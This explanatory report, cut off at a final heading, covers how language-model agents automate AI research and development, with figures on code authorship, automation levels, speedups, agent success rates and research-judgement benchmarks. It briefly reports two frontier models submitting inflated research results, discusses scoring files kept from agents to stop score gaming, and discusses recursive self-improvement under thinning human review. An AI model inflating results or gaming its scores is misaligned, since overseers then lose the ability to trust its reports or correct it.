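# Language models as research assistants in machine learning engineering, and the risks of closing the loop on AI development

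## What does it mean for AI to help build AI, and when is the loop closed?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own language models to help make the next ones. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Further training enables it to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Well-known examples include Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT models. Such models now write much of the code used to build their successors, start experiments and analyse the results. These tasks are part of AI research and development (AI R&D), which covers all the work of making a new model, from choosing an idea to the last test before release.

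AI development is described as a loop because its product, AI, also does part of the work. The loop is closed when AI systems carry out every step of building their successor, including choosing what to try, without needing a person. When this repeats and each system is better at building the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses that term for an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Some writers use the term more loosely, as in Axios' January 2026 article *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, which applies it to models that keep learning after their training has ended. Such a model changes through use, whereas a model used in AI R&D helps produce a separate, new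 one.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

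### Making a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable models of their day. Making one starts with pretraining. The model begins as billions of parameters, which are numbers with more or less random values. A training program feeds it text piece by piece. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the program adjusts the parameters to raise *p*, the probability of the piece that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the text. A large pretraining run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

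Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but is a poor assistant. Much of the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a faulty program. A set of tests or another model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Someone has to produce the tasks and scoring rules, which is a large job.

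Developers evaluate models throughout development. They test half-trained models to see whether a training recipe is working, and finished ones for skill, dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. All of this depends on infrastructure, which consists of the clusters of chips, the software that spreads one job across them, and the systems that deliver a finished model to its users. When chips fail in the middle of a training run, a person or an automated system has to notice and restart the job from the last saved copy.

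A full-size run costs so much that teams try most ideas on small models first, so much of their daily work consists of small experiments. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, based on interviews the research group Epoch AI conducted in 2024, describes a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result in which researchers came up with hypotheses quickly but spent most of their time implementing them. Even a tool that only wrote code would have shortened the slow part.

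*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026), a study the company published about its own workforce, reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the limit on what the agents could deliver. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees turned to "meta-work", building tools to see what the agents were doing and monitoring their pipelines.

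### The phases of research and development

The training stages don't show clearly who does what, because a task such as writing experiment code is part of every stage. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead sorts the work by its place in the research cycle. (O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations, described too broadly to capture much of the work in an AI laboratory.) Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

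A hypothetical example shows how these steps fit together. Suppose a team suspects that its model is bad at long calculations because it saw too few worked solutions in training. The team first decides whether to test this idea by weighing it against others that need the same chips. It then designs two small training runs that differ only in the share of worked solutions in the data, and chooses in advance the test that will compare them. Next, it builds the code that collects the solutions, cleans them and mixes them into the data. While the jobs run, somebody watches for faults and fixes any run that fails. The team then analyzes whether the two models differ by more than two identical runs would differ by chance. Finally, it writes a memo telling the people in charge of the large run what to change.

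Software can take over any one of these phases without the others. A team might automate all of its implementation work while its researchers still debate whether an idea is worth the computing power.

### From snippets to agents

According to Anthropic's essay, people at the company wrote code themselves until 2023. From 2023 to 2025, they used chatbots to write short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. They ran the code and copied any error message back to the chatbot, so everything that passed between the model and the computer went through a person.

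A coding agent removes that person from the middle. It is a language model that can run commands, edit files and start jobs on its own to reach a goal it was given. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until the agent meets the goal or stops without meeting it. By mid-2026, agents at Anthropic could also delegate hours of work to other agents. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a Chinese business press article on figures released by Anthropic, reported that about 30,000 agents were running on the company's internal platform at any moment. These agents assign one another tasks through a shared messaging system and correct one another's mistakes.

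The same article retells an example from Anthropic. A data pipeline breaks overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and in effect tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes a repair, tests it, deals with new problems that turn up, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. In the chatbot years, the engineer would have done all of this, with the chatbot perhaps writing a few lines of the repair.

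### Levels of automation

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5, according to how much of it current AI automates.

| Level | Name | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a text; the way people work stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives most of it and reviews everything |
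| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

In September 2026 Anthropic adapted the scale for its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, labelling the levels AL0 to AL5. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), compared the levels to those for self-driving cars and described AL5 as operation that needs no human intervention. Epoch AI's wording, "little or no" involvement, is looser, because a task could count as autonomous even if someone still checked on it once a week.

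The overnight repair is at level 4 because the engineer supplied the goal and remained responsible for the outcome. Anthropic placed about a quarter of its measured AI R&D at that level in August 2026, and none at level 5.

The scale applies to one task at a time, so a laboratory has a separate level for each task. It might be at level 5 for watching training runs, level 4 for writing experiment code and level 2 for choosing what to study. The loop closes further as these levels rise, but their average can mislead. If AI did nine tenths of the tasks without help but people still had to make every decision about direction, the average would be near the top of the scale even though the loop was still open.

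A closed loop also does not strictly require level 5 on every line. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing the memo with the main findings, if they can pass results to one another in other ways. Future systems might also make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, and a list drawn from human work would then miss what mattered. The ratings also involve judgement. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". According to 吕, Anthropic concedes that the border between collaborating and leading is a matter of opinion and that comparisons between laboratories need a common method and outside verification.

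### Once round the loop

Engineers ask the current model, N, for changes to the training software, and it writes and tests them. Researchers have it run small experiments and use the results to choose the data, reinforcement learning tasks and settings for the next large training run. That run produces a new set of parameters, which is model N+1. Model N has changed the code, data and decisions that produce its successor, rather than changing itself. If N+1 is more capable, the staff trust it with longer and vaguer assignments, so it does a larger share of the work on N+2. Each round improves both the model and the process for building the next one. Whether the rounds then get faster depends on how much harder each further improvement is to find.

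Parts of this loop already run outside Anthropic. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said in September 2026 that the company had deployed its model GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese-made chips within two weeks, and that an agent driven by the related model GLM-5.3 had done most of the work. 吕 reports both this account and Tang's view that full recursive self-improvement remained far off. The loop can also include hardware. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, proposed a circuit design that Google has built into the next generation of its AI chips.

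Whether the loop is closed depends partly on how much of AI development it is defined to include. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* is about systems that could handle the entire development cycle, from forming research questions to testing and refining new AI systems. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often argue that faster progress would need better chips, and that AI could not build those quickly enough. Under a definition that covers only software, the loop could be closed while people still built the chip factories.

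### Doing, choosing and judging

AI can do development tasks without choosing them, and it can choose them without making the final judgment on the results. In an example of the first case, each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. People set the goal and the correctness checks beforehand, and the model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code.

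The choices an AI makes in research can vary in scope. Anthropic's essay compares this range to the stages of a career. A new employee repairs an export button, a more experienced one gets a goal such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. In a project that the company published in April 2026, agents received an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents had wide freedom only in how to investigate it.

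Judging means deciding whether a result is real and whether it should go into the next model. AI already does some of this. Before a change enters Anthropic's code, an automated Claude reviewer checks it for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic also uses Claude to measure its own automation. The company assembled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records of July 2026. Claude investigated how each task was carried out, and, according to IT之家, a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

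If people choose the research questions but let AI judge the results, they base their decisions on reports that nobody has checked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) describes two frontier models that were asked to invent a training technique. Both submitted inflated results, which the researchers caught only by going through the work. On this evidence, the loop was still open in October 2026, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one extrapolation in which Anthropic's research is plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027.

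### Where the person stands

A human in the loop is a person who must direct, check or approve a step before it takes effect, though the phrase often covers looser arrangements. An engineer who reads each code change and accepts or rejects it is fully in the loop. An engineer who watches running agents and can stop them has less control, because the work goes ahead unless someone objects. Someone who only sets the goal on Monday and reads the report on Friday is even less involved in the steps between. Level 4 on Epoch AI's scale combines watching with approval of the output, so a person may have to approve the final result but none of the hundreds of steps before it.

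Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, too many for people to approve one by one. At one second each, a single reviewer would need over thirty years of nonstop work to approve them all. The company uses software to check actions before the agents carry them out, and IT之家 reports that about 50 top-priority transcripts a week reach human reviewers. The company has to decide which tiny share of the steps people will approve.

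## What work do models do in training code and experiments?

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a free project in which a coding agent runs overnight on a single chip, repeatedly trying to improve the program that trains a small language model. The user reads the results in the morning. The work inside AI companies is larger and messier, but much of it follows the same cycle.

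### One experiment, from request to result

Three files matter in autoresearch. A person writes the first in plain English, telling the agent what to explore, which limits to respect and what to do in awkward cases. The second is the training program, which contains the model's design, the training loop and the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. The agent may rewrite any of this program. The third file prepares the data and computes the score. The agent may not edit it, because changing the scoring could produce a better score without a better model.

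Data Science Dojo, a company that teaches data science, describes the loop. The agent first reads the instructions and the whole training program, which at 630 lines fits easily into a model's input. It decides on a change, edits the program and starts a five-minute training run. It then reads the score and the run's peak memory use from a log file. If the score improved, the agent saves the change as the new starting point; otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

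The score measures how well the trained model predicts validation text, which is text that it did not see in training:

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ *p* over all the pieces of text) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

As in the loss, *p* is the probability of the piece that came next. A byte is the space a computer needs to store one plain English letter. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different lengths. If one model treats a four-letter word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, the total loss for the word is 4 bits. If another model splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, the total loss is 2 + 2 = 4 bits. The second model has half the loss per piece, but both score one bit per byte and predict the word equally well.

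Suppose the agent's starting program scores 1.000 on this measure. The agent raises the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. The score falls to 0.996, so the agent keeps the change. Next it doubles the number of layers in the model. A bigger model can usually learn more from the same text, but it is slower, so it gets through less text in five minutes. The score rises to 1.010, so the agent removes the extra layers.

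The time limit makes experiments on the same machine comparable and allows up to twelve an hour. It also affects which ideas look best, since the deeper model might have performed better after five hours. Companies run the same risk whenever they test ideas on small models before a large run. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, for example, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

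The agent can also mistake luck for improvement. Training usually starts from random parameters, so two runs of equally good programs can get slightly different scores. Suppose the agent tries 100 changes that make no real difference, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The first has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original score. The second has to beat both earlier scores, a 1 in 3 chance, and so on down to 1 in 101 for the last. These chances add up to about 4.2, so the agent would on average keep about four useless changes and record them as improvements. A careful researcher would repeat each promising run with different random starting values, though this takes several times as much chip time.

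The person writes the instructions and perhaps revises them the next morning. Nobody has to look at an individual change before the agent builds on it.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic has each new Claude model rewrite the code that trains a small AI model, and measures how much faster the code runs. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

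The size of the speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, as Anthropic points out, so this result does not mean that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times faster. A simple training program may leave the chip idle while it loads data, calculate with more digits than the task needs, or repeatedly copy the same values in and out of memory. If the best possible version of a program takes one minute, an agent that finds it gets a 52-fold speedup from starting code that took 52 minutes, but only a twofold speedup if specialists had already brought the time down to two minutes. Frontier training code is probably closer to the second case, because waste is expensive at that scale and engineers have already spent a long time removing it.

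The comparison between Claude models is more informative than the comparison with people, because Anthropic gave the models the same task with the same checks. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup in eleven months is a large gain in finding speedups by trial and error. Anthropic says how long a person needs for a fourfold speedup, but not how far that person would get in a week, so the ratio of 52 to 4 does not compare the best a model can do with the best a person can do.

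Google DeepMind has used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to improve code for training Gemini, its frontier language model. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and their scores. It gives some of the better ones to Gemini, which proposes changes. An automatic evaluator then runs and scores the new versions, and the best join the collection for the next round. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers.

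The gap between 23% and 1% follows from how little of the total time the kernel took. If a component takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

fraction of total time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 1.23 and a saving of 0.01, *f* is about 0.05, so the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version could have saved only that 5%, and a 52-fold speedup would have saved nearly all of it.

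Even a one percent saving in chip time is worthwhile on a frontier training run. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve cut this kind of tuning from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Saving the engineers' time may be worth more to the company than saving chip time, since they can spend it on parts of the system nobody has tuned yet.

### Tracing a fault

Models also help engineers find out why training jobs crash, a task without the clear score of a speed test. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident, access to the cluster, and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. These settings are named values that a program reads when it starts, such as how much memory it may use or how much detail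 to write to its log.

The cause was a single obscure debugging flag, a setting programmers turn on to help find faults. Claude reproduced the crash reliably and then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic estimates that such work normally takes two to three days.

Changing one setting at a time is laborious, but if two jobs differ only in one setting and only one of them crashes every time, that setting is involved. The crash needs to be reproduced because jobs on a large cluster fail for many reasons, and one that stops failing after a change might have recovered anyway. People debug in the same way, but each test means starting a job, waiting for it and reading the log, often between other duties. An agent can start the next test as soon as the last one ends. The method can miss a crash that occurs only when two settings are on together, which would require testing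 combinations.

Anthropic chose this case as an illustration, and the two to three days are an estimate. More broadly, the company reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These are tasks where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Another Claude model graded the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections.

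Agents also do maintenance that people had put off. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors affecting Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because fixing other people's bugs means learning a lot of unfamiliar code.

Researchers at OpenAI now seem to take fewer of their technical problems to colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main help channels also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other human-staffed channel that had taken over the questions. One Anthropic employee regretted that such requests no longer went to colleagues, calling each one "a lost bid for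 human collaboration".

Public benchmarks test some of the same skills on a smaller scale. SWE-bench gives a model an open-source program and a real bug report, and the model's fix must pass the project's own tests. CORE-Bench supplies the code and data behind a published paper and asks the model to reproduce the results. Anthropic's June essay reports that scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench in two years, and from about 20% to near the maximum on CORE-Bench in fifteen months. Neither benchmark includes a live cluster with thousands of failing jobs, so the evidence on that kind of work comes mainly from the companies, which decide what to publish.

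### How much work researchers hand over

OpenAI measures agent use in eight-hour workdays, so a researcher who keeps four agents running from nine to five uses four agent-workdays. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the people worked. These figures measure running time rather than results, so an agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that spends a day solving the problem.

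Spending has grown even faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, read OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher's spending started near zero in February. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives October figures from OpenAI's November follow-up report: $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile. The median had risen 62% since September, which implies about $1,500 a day in September.

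These sums are calculated at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, so they don't measure what the computing costs the company. They also don't measure how much more work the agents did. OpenAI said the increase can reflect a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as greater activity. The median covers everyone the reports count as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

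*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside and outside the company. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes) a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, so the growth was not limited to research, though it was much larger there.

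OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. Every category had grown by August, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share. That fits OpenAI's account that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. However, tokens are an uneven measure of work, because an agent may need many thousands of them to write and test a program, while the decision to abandon the project can be stated in one sentence.

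Each researcher was also running more experiments on average. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of Codex, but OpenAI's computing power also grew considerably over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

In a survey in the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answers show how much researchers value the agents but don't measure what the agents produce.

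### How often the agents succeed

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish, and the trend chart also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

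Leaving out uncertain cases can change a success rate substantially. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%. The true rate would be 50% if all the uncertain tasks had failed and 80% if all had succeeded. Uncertain cases may well be the harder ones, since it is easier to tell whether a crashed job is running again than whether an analysis was sound.

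Many of the successes needed help. Over the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI therefore reported something stricter in November, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Task | Period | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
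| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

Inference and serving mean running a finished model and delivering its answers to users. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI updated its method for the comparison between March and October, so the November rates do not continue the September chart, and all the rates are estimates.

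The rates at least doubled in seven months, but OpenAI cautioned that they do not measure the change in the agents' ability alone, because researchers may also have changed what they delegate. As researchers learn which jobs suit an agent, they will delegate more of those, and the rate will rise even if the agent stays the same. However, researchers who come to trust an agent may give it vaguer and harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

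A task outside these percentages is not necessarily a failure. The 25% for complex inference coding counts only tasks that agents finished without help. The other 75% includes tasks where an agent needed one correction and then delivered working code, as well as tasks where it produced nothing useful. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counted all of these as failures and wrote that agents fail 75% of such tasks.

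The gap between monitoring and serving probably has to do with how easy each job is to check. Monitoring a training run means watching a few numbers, such as the loss and the speed, for patterns familiar to engineers. Serving code has to give correct answers quickly across many chips and work with several other systems, and some faults show up only under heavy traffic. The 79% is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the runs had problems. If nine runs in ten were healthy, a monitor that always reported "no problem" would be right 90% of the time but miss every problem.

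In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition assumes human direction and sets no success rate, a system can meet it and still complete only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, as in October.

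### Who wrote the code and who led the work

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its agent Claude Code in February 2025. The figure counts only lines merged to production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

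A share of lines says little about who decided what the code should do. An engineer may describe a function in detail, have Claude write all of it, correct it twice and then merge it, and every line still counts as Claude's. The share also says little about the amount of useful work, since an agent may write 200 lines where a person would have written 50. (Anthropic gives a similar warning about its figure that engineers merge eight times as much code a day as in 2024.)

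Anthropic tried to measure who leads the work by rating it on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports. More than 90% was rated at the level of collaboration or higher. Since none was fully autonomous, at least 64% was at the level of collaboration, where a person still makes the decisions. This explains how Claude can write more than four fifths of the code while leading only about a quarter of the work.

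Anthropic took the tasks from written records, including staff messages, and arranged them in a tree with 542 entries, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. The sample would miss work that left no written record, such as a conversation in which two researchers dropped an idea. If people do most of that work, the index overstates how automated the company is.

Claude also did much of the rating. Using one model to investigate and another to assign the level prevents an agent from grading its own session, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. Both might take an agent's confident summary as proof that it led the work, when an engineer had settled the main points in a meeting. They could also underrate the agents' role if the records mention every human approval but omit most of what the agents did. OpenAI's success rates in the September report similarly depend on an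 AI classifier. To check for bias, people would have to rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings, then compare the two sets.

Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor key metrics such as these.

### Poor code and faulty analysis

Anthropic considers code good if it works and other engineers can understand it and build on it. In late 2025, many of its staff still thought Claude's code was worse than human code. By mid-2026, many considered the two roughly equal, though Anthropic concedes that its staff do not fully agree.

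Code that works but is hard to follow causes trouble when someone has to change it. Training code carries a further danger because many mistakes don't make it crash. A program that accidentally feeds the model the same documents twice will finish but produce a slightly worse model. An engineer who wrote the program might suspect the data, but one who only approved it would have fewer clues to the cause. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

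Models can help find such mistakes as well as make them. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. Some of the company's best engineers had written the code with these bugs.

Faulty analysis is harder to spot than a broken program because there may be no test that would catch it. If a researcher checks every result as thoroughly as Epoch AI's staff had to check the two inflated ones, the researcher loses much of the time the agent saved.

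## How good are models at deciding what to try and what to believe?

Checking whether an analysis is sound takes research judgement, which many researchers call research taste. It is the skill of choosing which question to pursue, which result to trust and when to give up on an approach. People at AI companies still make most of these judgements. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of agents inside four frontier laboratories, in which the evaluation group METR found no sign that any of the companies let agents decide its research agenda or budget.

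The loop stays open as long as people decide what to try and what to believe, even if agents write and run every experiment. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but researchers had chosen those tasks. Poor judgement also wastes computing time, because a badly chosen experiment runs to the end, while a faulty program often crashes within minutes.

Tests of models' judgement from 2026 disagree sharply. In some, models beat experienced researchers. In others, experts rejected everything the models produced.

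### Picking the next step

Anthropic studied records of its researchers' sessions with Claude Code between January and March 2026. The researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing or why a benchmark score was low. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher chose a direction that took the session off course before it got back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work from before that choice and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

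Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With only 129 moments, the 64% rate could be off by about eight percentage points in either direction. The rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The choice of moments favours the models. A weaker chess player asked for alternatives to a strong player's 129 worst moves would improve on many of them, because almost any sensible move is better than a blunder. Some of the detours may also have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of model and human judgement, and uses the researcher's choice as a yardstick for comparing models with each other.

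To check whether a Claude judge simply favours Claude, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. In those cases the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This rules out a judge that always favours Claude, though a milder bias could remain.

Together, the two sets give a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole project. If a fraction *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and all the others are strong moves, then

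model's overall win rate = 0.64 × *d* + 0.20 × (1 − *d*)

If a researcher goes wrong in one decision out of five, the model would win about 29% of the time. It would win half the time only if the researcher went wrong in about two thirds of decisions. These figures are only illustrative, because real sessions also contain many middling moments that belong to neither set.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge could compare them with what eventually worked but could not determine what results they would have produced.

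### An open problem with a clear score

Anthropic's April 2026 project on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one tested a whole investigation rather than single steps. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. The score compares the result with a floor, which is how well the weak model does on its own, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers:

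share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The Claude agents, which worked in parallel and shared their findings, recovered 97%. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing.

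The agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as long as two researchers would have worked at forty hours each. The agents cost about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra time. That time was useful because the agents could use the score to check whether a method had worked.

The poor transfer to production-scale models suggests that some of the gain depended on details of the small test. Anthropic says the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction. People had already chosen the problem and the scoring rubric, so the agents never had to decide whether the problem was worth solving or what would count as an answer.

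### Designing experiments as well as an expert

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark that separates judgement from coding skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words, reads a report of the outcome and decides what to do next. A second model, the Coder, writes and runs all the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

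Twenty-four human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took the Researcher's role under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the expert baseline. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same score

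Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A multiplier of 2.3 means the model needs about 17 hours to reach the score an expert reached in the full 40. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result.

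Recent models have improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final result is. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before then it doubled every 14 months. Their final scores, regardless of the chip time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are possible because a model can reach the expert's score much sooner and then gain little from its remaining hours.

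Because the Coder is fixed and the Researcher never sees the code, TasteVal doesn't test whether a model would notice a bug in its own experiment or avoid ideas it couldn't implement. To see whether dividing the roles distorted the scores, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were divided, which is no detectable difference.

People also chose the eight problems and supplied a quick, reliable score for each. When the researchers hid the score on four tasks, two models had to build their own measures of progress and did worse. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since the experts could see the score while they worked.

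The transcripts show a weakness in how Claude Fable 5.1 decides what to believe. It rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds, so it could mistake luck for a real improvement, as an autoresearch agent does when it keeps a lucky change. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

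Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. None contained a major component that was new to the field, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this finding is better evidence of what the tasks demand than of whether models can invent.

### Choosing among their own ideas

In TasteVal the model receives a problem, whereas Kanke tested an earlier stage by asking six frontier models for small follow-up experiments to seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other models then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three model auditors assessed the results.

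The auditors and novelty checks classed 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' rankings were of limited use. Their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the first experiment the model had written down worked about as well. The models tended to write down obvious ideas first and then rank the experiments in roughly that order. On this evidence, the models are better at producing worthwhile experiments than at picking the best one, though the study had no human comparison and models supplied all the labels.

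Anthropic compared models with people in TASTE, an August 2026 benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would match their choice 50% of the time, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would match it 77% of the time.

### Open questions with expert reviewers

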